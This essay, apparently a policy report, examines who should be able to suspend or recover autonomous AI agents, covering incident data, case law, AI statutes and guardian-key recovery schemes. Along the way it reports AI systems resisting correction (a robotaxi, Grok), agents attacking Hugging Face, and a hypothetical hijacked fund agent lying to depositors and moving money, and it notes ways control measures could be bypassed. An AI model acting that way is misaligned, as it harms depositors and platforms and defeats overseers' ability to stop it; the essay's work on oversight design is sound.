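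The database also misses most successful stops, because there is usually nothing to report when a platform suspends an agent before it does any harm. At ten blocked attempts a week, Schwab alone would pass Perez's total of 34 platform and cloud cut-offs within a month, and few if any of those attempts would appear in a catalogue of harms. Harm that nobody notices is missing too. Leaving out successful stops makes platforms look worse than they are, while leaving out unnoticed harm makes them look better, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

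Using language models as coders adds some uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of the incidents, which sounds better than it is. When most incidents have the same answer, two coders will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models agreed on 80 percent of the incidents, and Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 63 percent of the incidents by chance, so they did clearly better than chance but still disagreed on one in five. They can also make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five.

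The main finding is more robust than it appears from these figures. Perez mostly decided close calls against his own argument, so deciding the contested ones the other way would raise the share of incidents with no stop from 80 to about 86 percent. The count of 34 provider cut-offs is less robust, because adding or removing a dozen incidents would change it by about a third.

Perez also asked why nobody had stopped the 972 incidents. In 340, someone had the means to intervene but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing.

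### How much of the off-switch argument survives

The argument for a distributed off-switch starts from agents that are beyond their operators' control, but hardly any of these cases involve one. Jacobs could review his agent's posts and change its code, and bank customers could change their passwords. For several days nobody at OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, but the company could still switch them off, and it ended the test once it understood what was happening. None of these agents' builders had deliberately locked themselves out, as TEE_HEE's did. Among Perez's 1,213 incidents, only two involved a system that resisted being stopped, and neither system had escaped its company. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which kept bringing up a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

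The claim that agents depend on other people's services is better supported, although the evidence is stronger for a power to exclude agents than for a power to halt them. Wikipedia and Hugging Face could each deny an agent what it was trying to get from them, but neither provided anything the agent needed to keep running. TomWikiAssist needed Claude, and OpenAI's agents needed OpenAI's computers. No outside model provider or cloud host halted an agent in any of these cases, though the fund agent would depend most on those companies.

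Platforms noticed conspicuous misbehaviour, usually within days. Wikipedia's editors can undo a bad edit, so this was fast enough to protect Wikipedia, but it was too slow to save Hugging Face's repositories. Nobody in these cases caught an agent committing a slow fraud, and Wikimedia's late discovery is a reason to doubt that a platform would.

Dividing these powers among several holders helped at least once, when Hugging Face acted on an attack that OpenAI had failed to prevent. The cases provide little evidence about whether many holders are harder to bribe or coerce than one. If Eliza Labs' allegations are true, a single platform misused its power and no other company could restore the accounts.

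The harm from mistakenly stopping agents is almost unmeasured. Nobody has published how many of the agents that banks turned away were following their users' instructions, or how the refusals affected those users. Without these figures, the premise that a wrongful suspension does less harm than having no off-switch rests on judgement about each kind of agent. That premise is easier to accept for an agent inside a stranger's servers than for one that was paying its owner's bills.

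## Who should be able to suspend an agent

X, a court and a government agency could each silence the fund agent's account, but they would act at different speeds and on different evidence. Perez proposes four questions to ask about any power to stop a machine:

- What can somebody stop, and could the stop itself do harm?
- Who has the authority to stop it?
- What evidence justifies a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people decide on a stop or dispute it?

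Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator. It stops only one machine, and nobody needs training to see the danger. Even so, in February 2026 a man near Boston was trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. Riders had passed him during that time, and he died ten days later. Trains are more complicated. When a passenger on a modern British train pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps moving. The passenger knows what is wrong, but the driver decides whether to stop there or at the next platform, where people can get off safely.

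With the fund agent, knowledge of misconduct and the authority to stop it are further apart. Depositors may notice that the agent is lying to them but can't stop it, and the cloud host that can stop it sees only an encrypted machine. Speed, the risk of abuse and the chance to appeal also matter, because a suspension can come too late, serve the wrong purpose or be a mistake.

### Six candidates

| Who decides | What they can stop | Evidence, and whose knowledge counts | Speed | Main risk of abuse | Appeal |
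|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform at its own discretion | Its own service | Whatever its staff and software find convincing | Minutes to days | Shutting out critics or competitors | Only if the platform offers one |
| Platform under legal duties | Its own service | Facts it must disclose and the account holder can dispute | Minutes to days | Vague terms that cover almost anything | Complaint, outside body or court |
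| Court | Any service whose provider it can order | Evidence that both sides can challenge | Usually weeks to years | Rich claimants wearing down poor ones | Higher court |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it order, possibly several services | Its own findings, often based on what companies tell it | Hours to months | Political pressure | Court, if the law provides for it |
| Model provider | The agent's use of the model | The agent's requests, which the provider can read | Minutes to days | Favouring its own products | Only if the provider offers one |
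| Shared industry body | Every member's service | Reports from members | As fast as members act | Established companies excluding newcomers | Only what its rules allow |

Platforms and model providers can usually suspend an agent fastest because they see its activity directly and need nobody's permission. That freedom also makes them dangerous. In the ElizaOS dispute, outsiders could not tell whether X was enforcing its rules or protecting its own business. Requiring platforms to give reasons and hear complaints would help, and it needn't slow them down, since they can suspend first and explain afterwards.

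A model provider can follow an agent's steps through its requests, but it can't easily check whether the information in those requests is true. Someone could make an honest agent look like a thief by feeding it false information.

Courts are best at testing evidence, but they are slow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) notes that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face four months earlier. But a court can act even when nobody knows who owns an agent. Perez cites *AMP v. Persons Unknown*, in which the English High Court ordered unidentified people to stop spreading intimate images from a woman's missing phone. A court could also order X or the cloud host to cut off an agent whose owner it can't find.

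Regulators with emergency powers can move much faster. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. But aviation has independent crash investigators, and airlines have engineers who can question the manufacturer. Perez observes that AI regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models and still rely on AI companies' own accounts.

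An industry body could warn all its members at once, but this would have the drawbacks of any shared blocklist. Competitors who agree to refuse a customer may also break competition law. Blycha and colleagues instead propose an independent legal registry that would tie each agent to an identified person or company. Cancelling a registration would end the agent's legal authority, which they call a "legal kill switch". Unlike Ball's registry, this one has no obvious place for agents that nobody owns. The fund could register through the company that launched it, but that company would then answer for an agent it can't control.

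### When US platforms may exclude automated visitors

A US platform can usually block an agent without asking a court. Most disputes have been about what happens when the block fails or the visitor challenges it.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using a program to copy eBay's auction listings for its own website. eBay had tried and failed to block the program, and the court treated its visits as a trespass on eBay's computers. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's highest court limited this theory, holding that an electronic message is not a trespass of this kind unless it damages the computer system or impairs its functioning. An agent that visits a site about as often as a person would is unlikely to do either.

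In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn had blocked hiQ, a company that copied LinkedIn users' public profiles. hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and an appeals court twice upheld the injunction. In 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, a lower court ruled that LinkedIn could enforce the ban on copying in its user agreement, and the companies settled with a permanent order against hiQ. Perez points out that LinkedIn won through contract and settlement, and that no court recognised a general right to exclude.

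*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns the Assistant, an AI agent in Perplexity's Comet web browser that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text identifying the visiting software, which would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

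A judge barred the Assistant from Amazon in March 2026. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore held that the user had accessed Amazon, with the agent's help, and that Perplexity had probably not broken either law. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the claim that the Assistant might not pick the best price.

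The Ninth Circuit vacated an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's AI shopping agents. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms. Perplexity had accused Amazon of objecting because agents don't look at advertising. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* states that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

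Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court again refused to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit went back to the lower court without a final judgment.

The ruling does not require Amazon to admit agents. Amazon can still try to detect and block them, and Cooley notes that the company may be able to sue for breach of its terms of service.

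This decision would do little to help the fund agent. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's observation that Perplexity's Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The court left open whether the result would differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one that contacts a website's servers directly. The fund agent runs without a user and connects to X from a rented server, so both questions apply to it. If X banned it and it opened a new account, a court might hold that the company behind the fund had accessed X without permission, and the company could then be liable for visits it can't stop.

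### Reasons and complaints under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act restricts how platforms suspend accounts. It covers hosting services with users in the EU, which include social networks and cloud hosts. If such a service suspends an account because it considers the user's content illegal or against its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the rule the user broke, whether software made the decision, and how to contest it.

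Online platforms, except small ones, must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and they may not rely on software alone to decide complaints. A user who loses can go to court or to a certified dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. A platform must warn users before suspending them for frequently posting clearly illegal content, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable period.

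These rights belong to people and legally recognised organisations that use the service, so an agent does not have them. An operator in the EU that runs an ordinary agent through its own account can probably exercise them, because the operator is the user. This is less clear when the agent is sealed. The company behind the fund opened the X account but can no longer use it, so X might argue that the company is not the user whose account it suspended. The company could reply that the contract is still in its name.

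X would send its reasons for a suspension to the email address linked to the account, which only the agent can read. The agent would have no legal right to complain, and the company that might have that right would never see the reasons. An agent could solve this by forwarding such messages to its operator, without letting the operator direct it.

The Act also does not cover some suspensions. The duty to give reasons applies when a suspension is based on the user's content, so a platform that suspends an account over an unpaid licence fee may not have to give any. A company that runs a model for paying customers may not count as a hosting service. The fund therefore has more protection against losing its X account than against losing its model, although losing the model would do it more damage.

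### Laws written for AI systems

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and corporate policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The table compares the EU and Vietnamese provisions with a bill in the US Congress.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status |
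|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A way for a human overseer to halt the system safely | Adopted, but delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | Developers and providers, with reporting duties for deployers and users | Fixing, suspending or recalling a system after a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Developers above set levels of computing power and revenue | Keeping the means to stop a system and obeying government orders to use them | Introduced in July 2026, not law |

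Article 14 requires "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but doesn't specify who may order its use or on what evidence. It gives no public authority control of the button. Another article requires deployers to suspend their own use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets a loan but not investing people's savings, so Article 14 would probably not cover the fund.

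Where the Article does apply, a sealed agent could still comply if its developer built in a command that halts the program and does nothing else. Such a command would not undermine the operator's claim of independence.

Vietnam's law gives the state a clearer role. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must act and notify the authorities, who can order a suspension, a recall or a reassessment. Perez considers this the most complete national allocation of responsibility for stopping AI. But the law assumes the developer can access the system. The developer of a sealed agent would have to ask the cloud host to shut the agent down, and Article 12 doesn't mention cloud hosts.

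The US bill would require a large developer to be able to stop its model from producing output, end a customer's access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a federal appeals court could then review the order.

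The bill would reach the fund through its model provider, if that provider were large enough. X and the fund's cloud host would have no duties under the bill in those roles. Perez also criticises the bill for responding only after an incident, and for setting no expiry date for orders and no conditions for resuming service.

### The order that withdrew two models

The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 is the best test so far of what happens when a state stops an AI system. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, went only to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.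 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The government cited national security and a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. It published neither the order nor a specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

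Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method, and the government checked that it worked. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The government did well on only one of Perez's four questions, because it could stop the models within hours. Its authority came from export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreign countries. Outsiders could not assess its evidence, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whose judgement of the risk should prevail. The stop also went far beyond its target, cutting off Americans whom the order did not mention. The process for restoring access was better designed, because it depended on evidence that Anthropic had fixed a particular fault. No law required this, so the next company might not get the same treatment.

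Blockchain Commons expects governments to demand identity checks and monitored sessions from anyone who wants to use the most advanced models, and it advises people to own their models, hardware and keys. The order shows that access to a rented model depends on a government's tolerance, but it doesn't show that identity checks will follow. Owning a model also protects harmful users as well as honest ones, because the provider can't stop either.

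An agent like the fund would be especially vulnerable to an order of this kind. Even if a provider could sort its customers by nationality, an agent that pays in cryptocurrency and has no identifiable owner could not show that it was a permitted customer, so a cautious provider would probably cut it off.

### Perez's emergency power over infrastructure

Perez wants to replace improvised orders with a power that the law defines in advance. Companies that control any of the six places where an agent can be halted would have to keep the ability to halt it. They would also have to agree on a plan before deployment, since halting an agent may require several of them to act. The responsible agency could order companies to interrupt a specified activity, but only to prevent serious and imminent harm. These orders could go to cloud hosts, model providers and operators of the gateways that connect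 agents to tools.

Each order would have to give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The order would state what has to happen before service resumes and who can confirm it. Anyone affected could ask for a prompt review. The companies would have to check that an order is genuine and that its sender has the authority to give it. The agent would have no part in this check and no way to disable the stop.

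The proposal fits sealed agents unusually well because its orders would go to the cloud host and model provider, which can still halt the fund, rather than to an operator that no longer controls it.

Perez's incident data give the proposal some support. Among the 632 incidents where a stop was possible in principle but unavailable, legal authority was missing in 506 and the technology was missing in 126. But 30 of the 35 agentic systems lacked the technology, which supports a duty to build it. Only six of those 30 were software agents, however, and most of the rest were vehicles and robots. The total for missing legal authority also depends on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Classifying the disputed cases as technical would reduce the legal share from 80 to 68 percent.

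Older laws show that governments can limit emergency powers. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own order when going to court is impractical, but for no more than sixty days. An agency regulating AI would probably need a power like the one in the Clean Air Act, because an agent can empty a wallet before a court rules.

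The proposal doesn't explain how the agency would learn of a danger in time. Perez wants businesses that use AI systems to have access to the developer's test records, and to be able to trigger an official evaluation by reporting credible evidence. He also favours enforceable access for independent evaluators. These measures would help with faults in a widely used model, but less with a single sealed agent that quietly defrauds its depositors, because the depositors may be the only people with evidence. An agency would need to accept reports directly from them.

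### When stopping an agent becomes censorship

An agent's account is also a means of speech, so a government agency that can order several companies to cut off an agent can silence it. The agency may not need to issue an order. An official can hint that a platform should act, the platform can suspend the agent and cite its own terms of service, and other companies can copy the decision. The government then avoids the legal limits on censorship, and each company can describe the suspension as its own choice.

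China's rules for generative AI already require providers to stop producing and transmitting illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct the problem. Perez notes that these rules are meant to control information and do not address how to halt a dangerous system, but an agency could use the same suspension mechanism for either purpose.

US law offers some protection, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. But coercion is difficult to prove. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the court ruled that plaintiffs who blamed the government for social media companies' removal of their posts lacked standing to sue, because they had not shown a sufficient link between official pressure and the removals. An agent's operator would face the same difficulty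 if X closed the agent's account after a private call from an official.

Review by a court may not be enough either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order as too broad, so the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this had not violated the judge's ruling. An agency that wanted to keep an agent offline could likewise replace a blocked suspension order with a similar one, unless the law required new evidence for every new order.

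The objection is stronger against a general power to silence agents than against a power to interrupt particular acts. Stopping the fund from sending $2 million to a thief doesn't prevent anyone from expressing an opinion. An emergency power could therefore cover acts such as theft, intrusion and sabotage of equipment, and a court could decide whether to silence an account.

This division isn't always clear. If the fund lies to attract deposits, its posts are both speech and part of a fraud. An agency could then block new deposits immediately and leave the account online with a warning until a court had heard both sides. Cutting off the model would be worse because it would stop the trading and any honest reply along with the lies.

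Publicity would also make abuse harder. The law could require companies to record every official request to suspend an agent, including informal ones, and to publish the record once disclosure would no longer help the agent do harm. Officials could still apply pressure privately, but to hide a request, they would have to persuade the company to break the law.

### What a suspension rule should contain

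No candidate does well on every question. A sensible arrangement would let the company that sees the harm suspend the agent immediately, but only briefly, and would have someone else decide on any longer suspension. The rule below is for platforms, model providers and cloud hosts. Its time periods are examples, and a hospital's agent would need shorter ones than a cartoonist's.

| Part of the rule | What it requires | How it would apply to the fund |
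|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Recorded evidence of serious harm, under way or imminent, or of a breach of a published term | The model provider logs instructions to send deposits to a known thief |
| Notice | Immediate reasons for the agent, its operator and the public, unless notice would help the agent do harm | X marks the account as suspended, so depositors know not to trust a copy |
| Time limit | 72 hours, then up to 14 days if a different reviewer finds that the evidence still justifies it | The fund regains its model after three days unless the reviewer extends the suspension |
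| Review | A decision within 48 hours of an appeal by someone who took no part in the suspension | The company, the agent or a depositor can appeal |
| Reinstatement | Conditions stated at the start, a named person to confirm them, and a gradual return | The fund resumes with a limit on the size of its transfers |

After 14 days, the company would have to obtain an order from a court or regulator, or issue a final decision that the people affected could challenge in court. A private company should not have to serve every customer forever, but it should have to say openly that it is ending the relationship rather than keep renewing a temporary suspension.

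**Who can appeal.** A sealed agent is not a legal person, but the reviewer could still accept a message signed with its wallet key as evidence. Depositors should also be able to appeal, because they may lose more than the operator does. The reviewer would have to group their appeals, because thousands of identical complaints could make it impossible to decide within 48 hours.

If a suspension lapses when the reviewer misses the deadline, a thief could resume stealing. If it continues automatically, a slow company could keep an honest agent offline without ever defending its decision. One compromise is to restore most of the service but keep blocking the disputed action. The fund could answer depositors and pay small withdrawals while its largest transfers waited for the reviewer.

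**How to stop safely.** Stopping a system can itself cause a disaster. In 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked for the night above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters put out a fire in its locomotive and left the engine off, as railway instructions directed. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. In response, Canada and the United States introduced new rules for securing parked trains.

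For the fund, securing the agent means cancelling its open orders and keeping withdrawals possible. The cloud host should act last. It should pause the machine where possible and not delete it, because deletion could destroy the wallet's only key.

A platform could require repairs before it lets a suspended agent return, as the regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft flew again only after the regulator had specified software repairs and new pilot training, which took 20 months. Nobody can repair a sealed agent unless its program allows upgrades, so a platform that demands a change to the program may be imposing a permanent ban without admitting it.

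Outside companies could impose other conditions on the fund. The model provider could switch it to a model that is harder to manipulate, an exchange could limit its orders, or X could let it reply to depositors but not advertise. If no such limit makes the fund safe enough, it should stay suspended, and depositors should be able to take their money out. If X restores the account, it should restore the agent's existing access and not give the company a new password.

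## Who should be able to recover an agent's account

Recovering an agent's account calls for stronger evidence than suspending it, and the consent of more than one person, because recovery lets somebody act as the agent. If X wrongly suspends the fund agent's account, it can restore the account a few days later with its followers and history intact, but if it gives the account to the wrong person, taking it back won't undo what that person did. The new holder can read depositors' private messages, post to followers who think the agent is still posting, and use trust that the agent built over months to collect money within an hour.

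Account recovery can also be slower than suspension. Once the account is frozen, nobody can do further harm through it, so people can take weeks to decide who should have it.

### TEE_HEE's seven-day timer

TEE_HEE's builders kept a way to recover its account. According to Nous Research, the program prints the account's credentials to its debug log seven days after launch, and the human administrator can then take the account back or pass it to a new AI owner. Phala dates the launch to 29 October 2024, so the builders' proof that they could not post as TEE_HEE held only until 5 November.

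Anyone can read this rule in the published code, but the timer releases the passwords on schedule even if the agent has behaved perfectly, and it can't release them early if the agent goes wrong on the second day. Anyone else who can read the log gets the passwords too. If the machine had lost its data on the third day, the builders could not have recovered the password or reset it by email. The release does not cover the wallet, so after a week the builders could speak as TEE_HEE but not spend its money.

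Users who hand an account to Marlin's service never get it back, so nobody can rescue the account if the service fails. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes the opposite approach, in which people let an enclave post from their own X accounts and could withdraw that permission on X's settings page. They never needed to recover their accounts, but followers could not tell from the account alone whether the enclave or the owner had written a post.

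### One key, several co-signers or a vote

Developers can let chosen people approve changes to a sealed program instead of setting a timer. Hu and colleagues interviewed a developer who listed three ways to govern an agent's keys: one person's key, a group of co-signers, or a vote of token holders.

Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, explain how software can enforce such a choice. An enclave normally encrypts its data with a key tied to one chip, so the data is lost if the chip fails. Dstack uses a separate key service, which lets an agent move to another machine. The service gives an agent's keys only to enclaves that run an approved version of its program. With co-signers, a change of program works like this:

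1. The developers publish the new version and submit its hash to a smart contract.
2. The co-signers sign their approval on the blockchain.
3. When enough have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list of approved versions.
4. The key service starts giving the agent's keys to enclaves that run the new version.

This is effectively a recovery procedure, because the co-signers could approve a version that prints the passwords or posts whatever they type. Outsiders can see every approval in the public record. But the example in *Dstack* has no waiting period between the last signature and the release of the keys, so a malicious version could empty the wallet before depositors had read its code.

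If one person holds the approval key, that person controls the agent, and so does anyone who steals the key. Requiring co-signers is safer as long as they are independent of one another. A second contract determines which agents the key service will serve at all, so whoever governs that contract also has power over the agent and can cut it off from its own data.

A token-holder vote involves the most people, but anyone can buy votes. In Agent Wars, a game that Phala describes, holders of an agent's "keys", a kind of share, make all management decisions by vote, with each vote weighted by the number of keys the voter owns. On Spore.fun, holders of a parent agent's token vote on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). In a post about Spore.fun, Phala warns of "vote sniping", in which attackers watch the public votes and then stake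 heavily to change the result. Phala proposes encrypting the votes, which would make sniping harder but wouldn't stop a rich person from buying votes.

Such a purchase can be profitable. Suppose the fund's voting tokens were worth $3 million in total and its wallet held $10 million. A buyer could gain control of the whole wallet by buying just over half the tokens for about $1.5 million, or somewhat more as the buying pushed up the price. The attack would cost even less if many holders didn't vote.

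### Counsellors and emergency councils

Some of Hu and colleagues' interviewees wanted to give people narrower powers. One proposed human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. Another described a counselor or group of co-signers who could approve an agent's upgrades or freeze it. A veto or freeze only stops the agent, but approving an upgrade can change who controls it. The two powers therefore need different safeguards, even if the same people hold both.

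A veto works only if the counsellor responds in time. An agent that trades every minute can't wait for a counsellor each time, so the rule would have to cover only large or unusual transactions. A counsellor could also demand a bribe for not using the veto. Outsiders can check how counsellors behave if every veto is recorded on a blockchain, but not if counsellors send private messages to the program.

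The nearest real example comes from Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. In April 2026 a thief took about $292 million from Kelp, a cryptocurrency service. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that two days later, nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's Security Council voted to freeze 30,766 ether linked to the theft, worth about $71 million. They had debated for hours and worked with law enforcement. Some users objected that a network whose council can do this isn't decentralised. CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* explains that the council froze the money by moving it to another wallet, which means the council could use the same power to take money.

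In November, the council acted again, recovering about $30 million linked to a hack of the exchange Binance. *Arbitrum Council Uses Upgrade Powers to Transfer Funds Linked to Binance Exploit* (Liberal TR Haber, 2026) reports that it did so by upgrading the network. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) says this raised new questions about who controls upgrades. Token holders were left to decide whether to release the money. About a month later, they had cast 160.6 million votes in favour, just above the required 150 million (CoinLab, *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum*, 2026).

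It would also make sense for an agent to have a small group that can freeze its money quickly and a larger group that decides more slowly who gets it. But a sealed agent's developer can build a safer freeze than Arbitrum's, because the program can stop signing payments and leave the money where it is.

### Spore.fun's automatic stop

An automatic rule can shut down an agent without counsellors. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, describe one version of Spore.fun's rule, which gives an agent a limited time, such as 14 days, to bring the total value of its token to $500,000. If it fails, it destroys itself and its remaining money goes to a common treasury. A developer described a slightly different trigger to Hu and colleagues, a two-week fall in the token's value. Token prices are public, so outsiders can check either condition.

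A low price isn't evidence of misconduct. Hu and Rong report that "snipers" (bots and people who buy up a new token the moment it appears) killed off a whole generation of agents. A fraudulent agent whose token sold well would have survived. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running, although it had produced 13 descendants over four generations. The developers also kept a kill switch that could shut down any agent at will, so the rule was not the only way an agent could end.

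The rule covers the agent's money but not its X account. Each agent created its X credentials inside its enclave, so when the server stops, the account may stay online with nobody able to log in. An abandoned account with many followers is an attractive target for someone who could persuade X's support staff to hand it over. An automatic stop would be safer if the agent first posted a closing notice and deactivated the account.

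### The ordinary support desk

A support desk can return an account at any time, on evidence that outsiders never see. It may also be hard to keep every human out of account recovery for a sealed agent. Hu and Rong note that X requires accounts using its developer interface to keep a verified phone number. TEE_HEE's builders removed the phone number because someone could use it to reset the password. An agent that follows X's rule therefore depends on whoever controls the phone line.

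Careful support is slow. oxy-zy (2024) complained on a Python forum that a recovery request had been pending for three weeks at PyPI, a site where programmers publish software, and asked why staff had to handle requests by hand. Another user, who had lost a phone, had waited more than three months. Meta's AI assistant handled requests much faster but gave thousands of Instagram accounts to strangers.

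For the fund, three months would be tolerable if depositors could withdraw their money in the meantime. The greater danger is that the company could recover the account without depositors knowing. X could prevent this by letting an account holder register, before the handover, who may later recover the account and how much public notice they must give. X would then have to refuse everyone else, including the person who opened the account, unless a court ordered otherwise.

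### Five guardians for the fund agent

Suppose the company builds a recovery rule into the fund's program before sealing it. The rule names five guardians, each with a separate key: the company, an accountant, a law firm and two people whom the depositors elect. Any three can freeze the fund immediately, but can order its transfer to a new manager only after seven days' public notice.

On Monday the agent starts sending money to an unfamiliar wallet. Three guardians sign a freeze, and the program stops trading, posting and accepting deposits but still pays withdrawals. On Tuesday the guardians conclude that somebody has hijacked the agent's reasoning, and they propose a new manager. The blockchain proposal shows the manager's name and the transfer date. Depositors who don't trust the manager have until the following Tuesday to withdraw their money.

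Some wallets for people already work similarly. Polygon, a blockchain company, imposes a 30-day wait on users who recover a wallet with a written phrase. The request is visible on the blockchain during the wait, which rules out an instant, silent takeover. Few people watch a blockchain every day, so the notice has to reach them some other way. Sequence's *Timed Recovery* describes a service that emails the registered address during the wait. The fund would need to contact every depositor, because an email to the agent's own address would reach only the frozen program.

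Suppose the fund has $3 million in cash and $7 million in other holdings, and depositors ask for $8 million back during the delay. The program has to raise $5 million by selling holdings, and selling in a hurry at 4 percent below the market price would lose about $208,000. If it pays the departing depositors in full, the remaining depositors bear the whole loss, and their $2 million shrinks by about 10 percent. Everyone would then have a reason to leave first, so the program should charge each withdrawal its share of the selling costs.

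The company can't act as the fund without two other guardians and a week's warning. Depositors can use attestation to confirm that the program contains this rule and lists these five keys, but not to find out who holds the keys. The company has to weaken its public claim about independence from "nobody will ever get the password from the program" to "nobody can get it quickly, secretly or alone."

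**Collusion and lost keys.** The number of signatures required involves a trade-off. Suppose each guardian independently has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three of the five are corrupt is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012, or 0.12 percent.

Suppose also that each guardian has a 10 percent chance of having lost their key. Both figures are invented to show how the threshold matters.

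| Signatures needed | Enough guardians are corrupt to order a transfer | Too few guardians have keys to act |
|---|---|---|
| The only guardian's | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| All five | About 3 in 10 million | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys is a reasonable compromise if the guardians who hold them are independent. If the company secretly controls the accountant and the law firm, it has three keys and can act alone, so the calculation no longer applies.

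Three corrupt guardians could name themselves as the new managers. Depositors could avoid any loss by leaving within the week, but those who missed the notice could lose everything. The guardians would also get the X account, and the delay would do little to protect a follower who first considers investing a month later. So the program should post a signed notice of the change before it hands over the password. It should send the money to the new manager's wallet and never release its own key, so that the new manager can't sign messages as the old agent.

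If three guardians lose their keys, nobody can freeze the fund or transfer it. Depositors can still withdraw, because withdrawals don't need a guardian's signature. Losing a third key would be worst during a freeze, because too few guardians would remain to lift it. A freeze should therefore end after 72 hours unless three guardians renew it.

There are two ways around the guardians. First, whoever runs the server could block the guardians' messages, so the program should check the blockchain for a freeze order before every trade and stop if it can't get up-to-date data. Second, the seven-day delay binds only the program, so X could still give the account to the company the same day unless X had agreed to follow the guardians' rule.

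### Agents whose operators have died or vanished

A sealed agent can keep working after its operator dies because it never needed the operator's password, but nobody remains to correct its faults or answer a lawsuit. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", like domestic animals that have gone wild. In their account, an agent can lose its owner when a person dies or loses the keys, or when an organisation run by votes stops voting. Blockchain records don't show whether an inactive owner has died.

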